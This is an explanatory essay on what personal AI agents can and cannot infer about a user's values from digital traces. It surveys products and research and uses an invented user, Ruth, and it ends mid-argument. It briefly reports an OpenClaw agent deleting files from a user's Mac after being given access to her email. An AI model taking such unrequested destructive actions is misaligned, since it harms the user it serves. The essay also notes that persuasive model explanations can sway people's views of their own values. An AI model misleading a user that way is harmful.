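# What a person's digital traces fail to reveal about their values

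## What do personal agents read, and what counts as a value?

A personal agent is an AI system that uses a person's data and accounts to carry out tasks for them, such as answering email, booking travel or chasing a refund. The agents now on sale run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. An agent needs information about what its user wants, and much of it comes from digital traces, the records a person's activity leaves on devices and services, such as messages, purchases, searches and location logs. Traces record some parts of a life in detail and others hardly at all. Psychologists, economists, doctors and philosophers were working on how much such records reveal about a person's values, and what anyone acting for that person should do about the rest, long before personal agents went on sale.

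Ruth, an invented user, has given her agent access to her email, online orders and calendar. Her cousin Dana invites her to a family weekend in a rented house in the hills, with a long walk on the Saturday, and wants an answer by Friday. Ruth tells the agent to deal with it. Her calendar is empty that weekend, and she bought hiking boots last April. She has turned down Dana's last two invitations, both times because of work. The agent can accept or decline in Ruth's name, or ask her a question.

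### What the agents on sale can reach

Ruth's arrangement is ordinary for late 2026. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud and works in whichever apps the user connects. The user also chooses how much access to give it, such as whether it can only read email or can also send it. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* lists the categories of app it can use as email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home. Muse can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and it can recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending them a dinner invitation, even if the user mentioned them only once.

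Google's agent, Gemini Spark, starts with the documents and mail that people already keep with Google. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) lists Gmail, Docs and Slides, and Duke University (2026) adds Sheets and Calendar. Google also announced links to Canva (design), OpenTable (restaurant bookings) and Instacart (groceries), which Spark was to start using within weeks. The user chooses which apps to connect, though Google's own tools need "zero setup", according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), on the Australian release. Google suggests having Spark check monthly credit card statements for hidden subscription fees, which would give it access to a good part of the user's spending.

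OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, at the end of September. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese text of the launch announcement. But Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found that a new dot could access only its own computer and asked for each further permission when a task required it. He could later let it use the files and apps on a Mac. By December OpenAI was offering dots worldwide on its Plus, Pro and Business plans. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses, including noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves. A dot can do this only if it can see what the user has bought.

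OpenClaw is the open-source program on which Meta modelled Muse. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) reports that people run it on their own hardware or on a cheap rented server and connect it to their messaging apps, calendar, email and files. One user in Bengaluru has it summarise the previous day's Gmail, vacuum particular rooms and track his groceries. He scans their barcodes so that it can warn him before they go off. He is deliberately creating a digital record of his kitchen's contents, which would otherwise have left almost no trace.

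All four products can read only what the user permits. Even with the broadest permissions, they are limited to what some app, service or device has already stored.

### From trace to act

Between Ruth's stored data and an email to Dana lie several steps, and information can drop out at each. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the research, give a compact notation for the process. Slightly simplified, it goes as follows. Call the data that the agent has gathered about a user D. From these the agent forms an estimate of the user's preferences:

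p̂ = p(D)

It then picks an action a by a rule, or policy, π:

π(a | s, h, p̂)

Here s is the situation outside the agent (Dana's email, the date) and h is the agent's own working state, including whatever it has fetched from memory. The estimate p̂ depends only on D and the method p. If two people had left identical traces, the agent would begin with the same estimate for both, however different they were. Where D is blank, the model's general assumptions about people fill the gap.

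**Collection.** Ruth's agent probably loses the most information at this stage. It has no access to her phone calls, a messaging app she never connected, or her dinner conversations with her sister. Some services also let users hold material back. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a general ChatGPT help page, explains that temporary chats neither create nor update memories. Connecting an account can add to what is stored. If the user has memory switched on, OpenAI allows eligible information from a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive to help personalise ChatGPT.

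**Summary into memory.** Years of email are too much to reread for every errand, so an agent condenses them into a profile, the stored description of a user that it builds from traces and consults when it acts. A profile may be a list of attributes or a few sentences of prose. OpenAI acknowledges that memory does not keep every detail of every conversation. In Ruth's case, the agent might shorten the two refusals to "usually declines family events, busy at work". A summary that short would omit the end of her second refusal, "please ask me again next year".

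**Retrieval.** An agent can have a detail in storage and still not use it. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when this seems likely to improve the answer. Suppose Ruth wrote to a physiotherapist about her knee last autumn. That message matters a good deal to a weekend built around a long walk, but a search prompted by the invitation may well miss it because it doesn't mention Dana, family or hills.

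**Inference.** The agent must now infer what Ruth wants from what it has retrieved. Xu and colleagues separate explicit preferences, which users state themselves, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. Explicit preferences are more informative to a developer, but users state few of them, so systems rely on the implicit kind. Ruth has never typed "I would like to see more of my family" or the opposite. The agent has two refusals, an empty weekend and a pair of boots. Researchers can measure how often guesses from material like this are right. The doubt tends to get lost at this step, when "usually declines" becomes "does not want to go".

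**Action.** An agent's reply may not show how unsure the agent was. An agent that is 60% confident in accepting an invitation sends the same acceptance as one that is 99% confident. Meta and Google both designed their agents to ask before they send an email or spend money, which gives the user a chance to correct mistakes. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* describes having Muse find an important missed message and draft a response, which the writer edited with Muse before it went out. Such editing lets users restore what the earlier steps lost, if they read the draft with some care. Without a working check, an agent's mistakes can do harm. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) recalls that Summer Yue of Meta gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and then found it deleting files from her Mac.

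In Xu and colleagues' scheme, the outcome of each action also goes back into the data and refines the estimate. If Ruth's agent declines and she lets the refusal stand, her outbox holds three refusals instead of two. The case for declining next time looks stronger, although Ruth herself has given no new evidence.

### Trace, behaviour, preference and value

The boots are useful for keeping four things apart that product announcements tend to run together.

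The trace is a line in an order history: one pair of hiking boots, size 39, $140, 11 April, home delivery. The behaviour is what somebody did, in this case Ruth buying the boots. Inferring the behaviour from the trace already requires assuming that Ruth placed the order, because her daughter uses the same account.

A preference is what a person would choose from given options in a given situation. Ruth took this pair over a $90 pair on that evening, from that shop's stock, with $140 to spare. This is real information about her, but it is tied to those options and that moment. It doesn't show which pair she would have picked if the cheaper one had come in her size.

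A value is a lasting goal, such as security or independence, by which a person judges options across many situations. Ruth may have bought the boots because she wants more adventure. She may have slipped on an icy pavement in February and wanted better grip. Or she may have bought them to join a recently widowed friend who walks every Sunday, so that her friend doesn't have to walk alone. The order line looks the same in each case, but the reason behind it affects how Ruth might answer Dana's invitation. A taste for adventure is some reason to accept, fear of another fall is a reason to hesitate over a long hill walk, and loyalty to her friend might lead her to decline so they can walk together that Sunday.

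Meta writes that Muse remembers "what matters to a person", and OpenAI that a dot learns its user's preferences and way of thinking. Meta's own examples, a saved recipe and some friends' diets, are facts and preferences. Research on agents also tends to focus on preferences. Xu and colleagues sort them into behavioural ones (tone, style of reasoning, personality-related traits) and topical ones (interests, opinions, likes and dislikes), and neither category is quite what psychologists mean by a value. An agent can do a lot with preferences as long as new choices resemble past ones. But Dana's invitation has little in common with a shoe shop, and to apply anything it learned in the shop to the invitation, the agent needs some idea of what the boots were for.

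### The Schwartz values and how to measure them

To judge whether an agent has read someone's values correctly, a researcher needs a list of values and a way to measure them. Researchers usually use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's framework, which has ten values (split into nineteen in a later version). *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely accepted theory and measurement of human values.

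| Value | What a person who holds it cares about |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently; creating, exploring |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success, judged by social standards of competence |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
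| Tradition | The customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people close to one |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together in the same person, while opposite values conflict. Researchers can use this pattern as a check, because anything that rises with one value, such as a political attitude or a habit, should also rise with that value's neighbours and fall with the values across the circle.

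The most widely used instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). It gives short portraits of imaginary people rather than asking respondents how much they care about an abstraction like freedom. One portrait begins "It is important to him to be rich" and adds that he wants money and expensive things. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One version has 40 portraits, while the European Social Survey uses 21 and the World Values Survey uses 11.

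Some people agree with nearly everything, so the researcher subtracts the respondent's average over all the portraits from each rating. If Ruth's ratings average 4.2 overall (with 6 as the closest likeness) and 5.5 on the security portraits, her security score is +1.3. A neighbour who also averages 5.5 on security, but 5.1 overall, gets +0.4. Security is therefore more important to Ruth, relative to her other values, than it is to her neighbour, and in Schwartz's theory this relative importance guides what people do.

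The PVQ is still an imperfect measure. Subtracting the average corrects for one answering habit but not others. For example, Ruth may mark the portrait she would like to resemble, or the one she thinks a decent person should resemble. Translation can also change an item's meaning, as in an older questionnaire used by Smallenbroek and colleagues, where "family security" became "the family" in Dutch. They also note that the 11-portrait PVQ covers only part of the value circle. So if a reading of Ruth's traces puts benevolence low and her questionnaire puts it high, the mismatch alone does not show which is wrong.

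### What is missing, and why

Ruth's traces leave out at least three things that bear on Dana's invitation. The first is private deliberation, which includes talk away from the keyboard as well as silent thought. For several evenings Ruth has been asking herself whether she was unfair to Dana, and she has mentioned it only to her sister, on the phone. The second is unrecorded history. Ruth may have been unfair in a quarrel over the care of an aunt, which happened years before she opened her present email account. The third is a change of mind. Ruth's two refusals were honest when she wrote them, but since the winter she has stopped putting work ahead of family.

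Some of these absences are accidents, such as the quarrel that happened before Ruth had an email account. Others depend on what the missing data would have shown, and statisticians call such data missing not at random. Suppose Ruth speaks of Dana ten times in a year, six times fondly and four times angrily. If a fault deleted half of these remarks at random, we would still expect about 60 percent of the rest to be fond, and the agent would have a small but fair sample. If Ruth puts the fond remarks in emails and saves the angry ones for the phone, every remark the agent can read is fond, even after twenty years of email. More data of the same kind would make the agent more confident but no more accurate. Privacy features can add to the effect. OpenAI advises people to use a non-personalised temporary chat when they do not want a conversation to feed memory. This is sensible advice, but it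 means that the subjects a person guards most closely are among the most likely to be missing from the profile. An agent will struggle to notice this from the traces alone, because a subject Ruth avoids can be just as absent from them as one she does not care about.

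## How accurately can a person's values be read from their traces?

Ruth's agent has no access to her phone calls, but it has years of her email, and an incomplete record may still reveal a lot. Researchers were measuring how much such records reveal long before anyone sold a personal agent. Most of the early work tried to use social media to predict personality traits, which are a person's usual ways of feeling and behaving.

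*Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give volunteers a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and, with permission, collect their Facebook data. They turn the data into numerical features, use these to predict each person's questionnaire score, and correlate the predicted scores with the real ones. A correlation of 0 means the predictions carry no information about who scores higher, and 1 means they track the real scores perfectly.

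*Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled the results of many such studies and found correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) gives the other three correlations as 0.33 for neuroticism, 0.35 for conscientiousness and 0.39 for openness. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, 2023) reports that Marengo and Montag found a correlation of about 0.34 when they pooled the Facebook studies. Predictions improved when researchers combined several kinds of trace or added demographic data.

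If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.4 correctly identifies the more extraverted of two random Facebook users about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.3, it is right about 60% of the time. An advertiser with ten million users can make money from that advantage, but it is weak evidence to rely on when answering one person's email.

These are also traits rather than values. An extraversion score might help predict how much Ruth would talk over dinner in Dana's rented house, but it has little bearing on how much she would mind missing the dinner. Two equally sociable people can direct their sociability toward quite different things.

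The best early evidence on values themselves comes from *Values in Words* (Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, 2015). The researchers collected writing, questionnaire scores and information about behaviour from 767 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and applied what they had learned to the status updates of some 130,000 Facebook users. Values drawn from people's free writing predicted their behaviour better than the standard questionnaires did. Part of the reason may be that questionnaires limit people to preset categories, while people writing freely can describe a value in their own words. In *Collective self-understanding*, Cork, Everson and colleagues (2022) recount Boyd and colleagues' complaint that a value such as being "a good mother" does not fit neatly into any of Schwartz's ten values.

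This is a point in favour of reading text and one more reason to distrust questionnaires as a yardstick, though nearly all the studies below use one. But the 767 people were writing because researchers had asked them to, whereas Ruth has never set out to tell her agent what matters to her.

### A month of conversation

Large language models made it possible to infer values from ordinary conversation instead of likes and friend counts. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried this in *AI and My Values*, using their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Twenty people, aged 23 on average, chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend and bring up new topics, and they did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics ranging from rodeos and video games to guilt about a PhD.

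The participants also filled in the 57-portrait version of the PVQ, which covers nineteen values with three portraits each. A model then read each person's chats and answered the same 57 items on that person's behalf. Its answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. The two sets of value scores correlated at about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

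A model could reach some of that agreement without using the chats. If people's answers were spread evenly over the six points, random guessing would land within one point 44% of the time. A model that answered 4 to everything would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. So Yun and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa for each value, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

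The share of ratings within one point can be high even when kappa is low. For achievement, the model was within one point 79% of the time, with a respectable kappa of 0.41. For independence of thought, it was within one point 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.01. Presumably nearly everyone in the group rated independent thinking highly and so did the model, which produced frequent agreement but almost no evidence that the model could tell one participant from another. Kappa was also low for tradition (0.15), wealth (0.11), the security of society (0.08) and concern for one's public image (0.07).

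The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, a bias that Yun and colleagues think probably came from its training data. An agent with the same bias might conclude from Ruth's two refusals that she guards her independence, when another reader would conclude that she feels bad about not turning up. People with traditional or security-minded values are most exposed to this error, and Yun and colleagues suspect that their young group contained few of them.

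Participants could read the model's reasons for each answer, which show how some guesses went wrong. One man rated being wealthy 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2, citing a cheap but good kebab he had mentioned eating for lunch. In another case, the model mistook a woman's feeling about herself for concern about her reputation. She had told Day that she existed "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model gave avoiding shame the highest rating, with a stated confidence of 95%. She gave it a 3, because she doesn't much care what other people think of her.

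But it could also be impressively accurate. It gave another participant a 5 for wanting a secure and stable country, matching his own answer, although national security had never come up. It had inferred this from his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. He was struck that it had not given him a 6, because he had also talked about the horrors of war.

### Speaking for someone

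An agent that replies to Dana has to write as Ruth, not just fill in a questionnaire about her. Yun and colleagues tested this with four versions of each participant, called personas. One was based on the participant's chats and another on their nineteen PVQ scores. A third had random values, and the fourth was meant to be the participant's opposite. Each persona answered five questions: one about wealth and its responsibilities, one about community versus individual freedom, and three that the participant would use to vet a new friend. Participants rated every answer on the PVQ's scale, where 6 again meant the closest likeness, without knowing which persona had written it.

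On a scale where a rating of 1 is 0% and a rating of 6 is 100%, the average ratings were 77% for the chat persona, 73% for the questionnaire persona, 51% for the random one and 35% for the opposite. The 77% corresponds to an average rating of about 4.9 out of 6, not to the share of answers that the persona got right. The random persona reached 51% with bland, agreeable answers, in which people will partly recognise themselves.

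The chat persona's lead over the questionnaire persona is small and may partly reflect style. Participants rated whether an answer sounded like them, so their ratings could depend on its wording as well as its content. The chat persona could copy their phrasing, which the questionnaire persona couldn't do from nineteen numbers. The questionnaire persona was slightly ahead on the question about wealth, 77% to 76%. The chats helped more on the personal questions because they supplied details such as one woman's fear of heights.

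When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, fifteen of the twenty preferred the one based on their answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and five preferred the one the model generated. Some of the five had misread questions on the questionnaire. One, who is Korean, attributed her cautious answers to a Korean habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

Thirteen participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but Yun and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that it understood theirs. They distinguish perceived alignment, how well people feel the model has captured their values, from actual alignment, how well it has, and note that a persuasive explanation can raise the first without changing the second. One man had rated the security of his country a 5, but the model gave it a 2 because he never talked about it. After reading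 this explanation, he agreed with the model, saying, "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or the fluent explanation may have led him to disown a value he holds. The study's results can't show which happened, and an agent that showed Ruth a summary of her values and got her approval couldn't tell either.

### Knowing people and knowing Ruth

Larger studies have tested "digital twins", language models that are given a lot of data about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The toughest test so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as demographics, personality, reasoning and money. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and put the same questions to the twins. The studies measured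 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

A twin's accuracy score depends on how close its answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The researchers also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between twins and humans across all participants. For comparison, they ran the same model with less information and included a set of random answers.

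| What the model had on each person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500+ questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With the 500 answers, the model is 75% accurate, only 2 points more than the 73% it gets with no information about the person. The answers did help it tell people apart, but with a correlation of 0.197, it would put two random people in the right order only about 56% of the time, on the same bell-curve assumption as before. Other models and settings raised the correlation to 0.232 at best.

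Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model starting from how people answer in general and adjusting too little for the personal data. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of the model that had no personal data than to those of the people they were copying. The correlation was also lower on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others, as is often the case with questions about values.

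Other studies report much higher correlations, and much of the difference comes from what they correlate. In an invented example, Ruth, Dana and Ruth's neighbour Sam each rate how much they care about four things, from 1 to 6, and a model predicts their ratings.

| | Ruth: real, predicted | Dana: real, predicted | Sam: real, predicted | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people close to me | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 4, 5 | 0 |
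| Being independent | 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 5, 4 | 0 |
| Keeping up family customs | 4, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0 |
| Being rich | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 0 |
| **Correlation across questions** | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.75 | |

The model's predictions reflect that people in general care more about their friends and relatives than about being rich, but they don't show how individuals differ. Ruth cares most about helping the people close to her and Sam cares least, yet the model predicts a 5 for both, and it does no better on the other three rows of the table. Even so, every prediction in the table is within one point of the truth, and the accuracy on Peng and colleagues' measure is 0.80. The model predicts that Ruth cares a lot about helping people and very little about money, and the correlation across her four answers is 0.84.

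General knowledge of this kind is useful. An agent that assumed Ruth was like most people would often be right, and Dana's invitation does call for a within-person comparison, between Ruth's family and her work. But the agent could have made that assumption without opening her email, so the correlation across people is the better test of what a model has learned from someone's own data. VAPT's 0.58 is harder to interpret because Yun and colleagues report it at the level of whole values, so some of it may reflect an order of priorities that most participants shared.

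### Interviews, surveys and daily logs

Joon Sung Park and colleagues built the best-known digital twins from interviews, in a study summarised in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer surveys as that person. People don't always give the same answers twice, so Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency two weeks later. If a participant repeats 75 of 100 answers and the model matches 60, the model's normalised accuracy is 0.80.

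Predictions from the interviews had a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, compared with 0.74 for predictions from demographics alone. The interview-based figure was 0.80 for the Big Five personality traits and fell to 0.66 for economic games, which are closer to an agent's job because people make choices about money instead of describing themselves.

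Park and colleagues also report a much higher correlation than 0.197, but Peng and colleagues point out that they calculated it across questions, one person at a time, which is the method that gives higher correlations in the table above. Peng and colleagues also worry that outsiders cannot check how far the test questions differed from what the interviewer had already asked, because the interview data are not public. If Ruth spends ten minutes telling an interviewer about her politics, predicting her answers to a political survey is not very impressive.

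Kinzinger and Hartmann's own results suggest that this kind of closeness matters a great deal. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years, and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best correlation, calculated across people, was 0.59, so twins can tell individuals apart, at least when the new questions come from the same survey as the old ones. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on fresh studies, which I suspect accounts for much of the difference.

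More data also helped, but with diminishing returns, since the least informative quarter of the survey added little. More data may not settle what a record means if it fits several different values.

All of these people were answering questions, not leaving traces in the ordinary sense. The nearest thing to a test on daily records is JARVIS-Bench, from *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It covers everyday preferences in areas such as food, work, leisure and shopping, but not values. For 28 to 44 days, 42 people logged their meals, work, purchases, entertainment and sleep in a phone app, often with photographs. They also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and 54 language models were tested on how well they could predict the answers.

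With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for blind guessing. With the full log, they averaged 47.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best with the logs, at 55.0%, while the older GPT-5 scored 43.4%. Without the logs, the two were within about a point of each other, so newer models seem to get more out of the same record. Questions that cut across several areas of life were the hardest, so an invitation that involves Ruth's family, her work and her knee would probably be one of the harder cases.

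However, a model invented about half of the events in those logs. To fill out the sparse diaries, Zhang and colleagues had the model summarize each person's survey answers and then write extra events that would show those preferences. The summaries didn't name any survey question or answer option, but the invented events still contain hints about the answers that the models then had to predict.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the invented events mattered by removing them and rerunning four of the models. The three stronger models scored between 38% and 39% with only the real events, compared with between 34% and 36% with no log. The weakest model did worse with the real log than with no log. They conclude that the invented events make the signal denser but do not create it. The real diaries do seem to hold some signal, but removing the invented events eliminated more than half of the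 three stronger models' improvement over having no log. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

A month of real logs added about three to five percentage points, while a two-hour interview raised normalised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.83. The studies used different scales and questions, and none tried both methods on the same people, so the size of the gap is unknown. It is still plausible that interviews help more, and the amount of text can't explain why, since the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words and Ruth may well write that much email in a fortnight. An interviewer can, however, ask Ruth why she turned Dana down twice, when her calendar shows only the dates.

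## Why can the same record fit different values?

Suppose a device recorded everything Ruth did, down to the items she picked up in a shop and put back. To infer her values from that record, her agent would still need some idea of how people turn what they want into what they do, which the record doesn't contain.

### What a choice reveals

Economists have a rule that if Ruth could have had either of two things and took one, she preferred the one she took. They call this revealed preference and usually trace it to Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1938 that economics should study behaviour.

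The rule assumes that Ruth knew about both options, was free to take either, understood what each would lead to, and picked the one that served her goals rather than the most convenient one. In practice, money or circumstances often determine what people do. Ruth may also have misjudged an option. Perhaps she turned down Dana's first invitation because she thought Dana had only asked out of duty. Her refusal would then reflect that belief as much as a wish to work, and with a different belief, she would have accepted even though her values were the same.

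Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that make these assumptions precise, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both describe a person by a reward function r(s, a), the payoff from taking action a in situation s. The person also has beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that sets how much later payoffs count. She acts so as to make the expected total as large as possible:

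r(s₀, a₀) + βr(s₁, a₁) + β²r(s₂, a₂) + …

Researchers work backwards from observed choices to the reward function that would make those choices the best ones, allowing for some randomness from things they cannot see. This method, known in machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning, can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe its largest published use, in which a team at Google estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The method's assumptions are easy to grant for a driver, who nearly always wants to arrive, often knows the alternatives and may make the same trip every week. They are harder to grant for Ruth, who answers an invitation to a house in the hills only once.

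Even if a person is perfectly rational, several reward functions can lead to the same choices. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change the person's preferences. Observing the person in enough different situations would resolve much of the rest. The serious difficulty is that people are irrational in regular ways. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. A method that treats every departure from rationality as a random mistake will conclude that the smoker wants to smoke, because they do it so often.

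### An impulsive system and a reflective one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of someone like the smoker, in this case a person scrolling through a stream of items such as videos. The user has two decision-making systems. System 2, which is reflective, decides whether to open the app and benefits from the videos until it has had enough. System 1, which is impulsive, reacts only to the current video. If that video grips system 1, the user goes on to the next one whether or not system 2 has had enough.

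Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average benefit of a video to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the benefit the user could have had by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each video, that system 2 wants more.
- p is the chance that a video grips system 1, which the researchers call its "moreishness".

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of those costs W. Adding the two stretches together gives:

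expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is below zero, system 2 never opens the app.

Say Ruth watches gardening videos, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.75. She wants four videos on average and gains 2 from each, for a total benefit of 8. The app's makers then start choosing videos that are more gripping but no better.

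| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Judging by how much Ruth watches, the app gets better and better until she abruptly quits. Her benefit falls the whole way.

Now suppose the makers leave p at 0 and raise q to 0.875 by finding videos that hold Ruth's interest for longer. The log again shows an average of eight videos, but her benefit is 16 instead of 4.

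The app makers in the model want only to please their users, but they go wrong because they assume that people want whatever they watch. A personal agent with no advertisements to sell could make the same mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the mistake is small when no video is very moreish and all are about equally valuable. In that case, choosing whatever people watch longest comes close to what is best for them.

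The makers could work out p if Ruth also told them how many videos she had meant to watch. If she had meant to watch four and the log shows eight, the four unwanted ones imply that p/(1 − p) = 4, so p = 0.8. The makers could not work this out from session lengths alone, however many they had, but the method requires Ruth to know how many videos she had meant to watch.

The model also assumes that system 2's wishes are Ruth's real ones, which some people reject. Lyngs and colleagues present the argument through a fictional meeting of technology executives. One proposes to minimise the regret that users feel when they look back on what they did. A libertarian colleague objects that this overrides what people want now for the sake of an imagined ideal self, and an ethicist adds that someone might have regretted the alternative even more. Perhaps, after a hard week, Ruth wants to spend the evening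 watching all of the gardening videos, including the last four.

### The inversion problem

The same three researchers, joined by Jens Ludwig, later named the general difficulty. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) uses the term for any task where the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, so that someone has to infer the state from behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance because physicists know how water temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Without the physics, even a million more echoes would not give the distance. Similarly, more behavioural data help an algorithm predict behaviour but don't provide the rule for inferring wishes from it.

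One invented example is a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner had kept only small bags of Doritos in the house, as a compromise with himself. The pantry detects that he finishes them, so it orders large bags, then more large bags. Its predictions of what he will eat are excellent, but he eats far more Doritos than he wants to.

*The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. For white users in the United States, Feed placed posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and it did the reverse for Black users. In India, it placed Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The gap remained after the auditors allowed for how interested users were in the content, yet users who stopped to think valued both groups' posts about equally. The auditors did not see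 the same pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more slowly. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, so Feed had apparently learned from users' quick reactions.

This suggests that an agent should give more weight to acts that took some thought. If Ruth refused Dana's first invitation within forty seconds but took four days to refuse the second, the second refusal is better evidence of what she wanted. Kleinberg et al. recommend comparing quick and slow behaviour, but warn that behaviour "less prone to bias" can still be biased. To estimate what Ruth would choose with more thought than she gave to anything in the record, the agent needs a mathematical model of how thought changes choices, but psychologists usually know only the direction of such effects and rarely their size.

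Partial corrections can still be useful. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page, even when better ones appear lower down. Researchers measured this habit with eye-tracking, and search engines could then correct for it without knowing anything else about what the searcher was thinking.

### One policy, several Ruths

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much an observer could infer about a person's preferences without any assumptions about her psychology. They suppose that the observer already knows her whole policy, π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her would reveal nothing more.

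Two things about her remain hidden. One is her reward function, R, which here gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The other is her planner, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her good sense, bad habits and blind spots. (This p has nothing to do with moreishness.) Together the two must produce what she does:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find R, but has one equation with two unknowns. Similarly, if we know only that two integers multiply to 12, they could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

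Take a weekend when Ruth had both an invitation from Dana and unfinished work, and chose to work.

| Planner | Reward for working | Reward for seeing Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: works whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Human: gives in to whoever asked last, in this case her boss | 0.3 | 0.9 |

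Ruth works in every row. The observer can extend the rational reading to her entire life by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Reversing the signs of those rewards and having the planner seek the lowest score gives the anti-rational reading. The indifferent planner ignores the rewards and contains only a list of what Ruth does. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

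When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. It ought to get rid of an anti-rational Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and they show why the rule fails:

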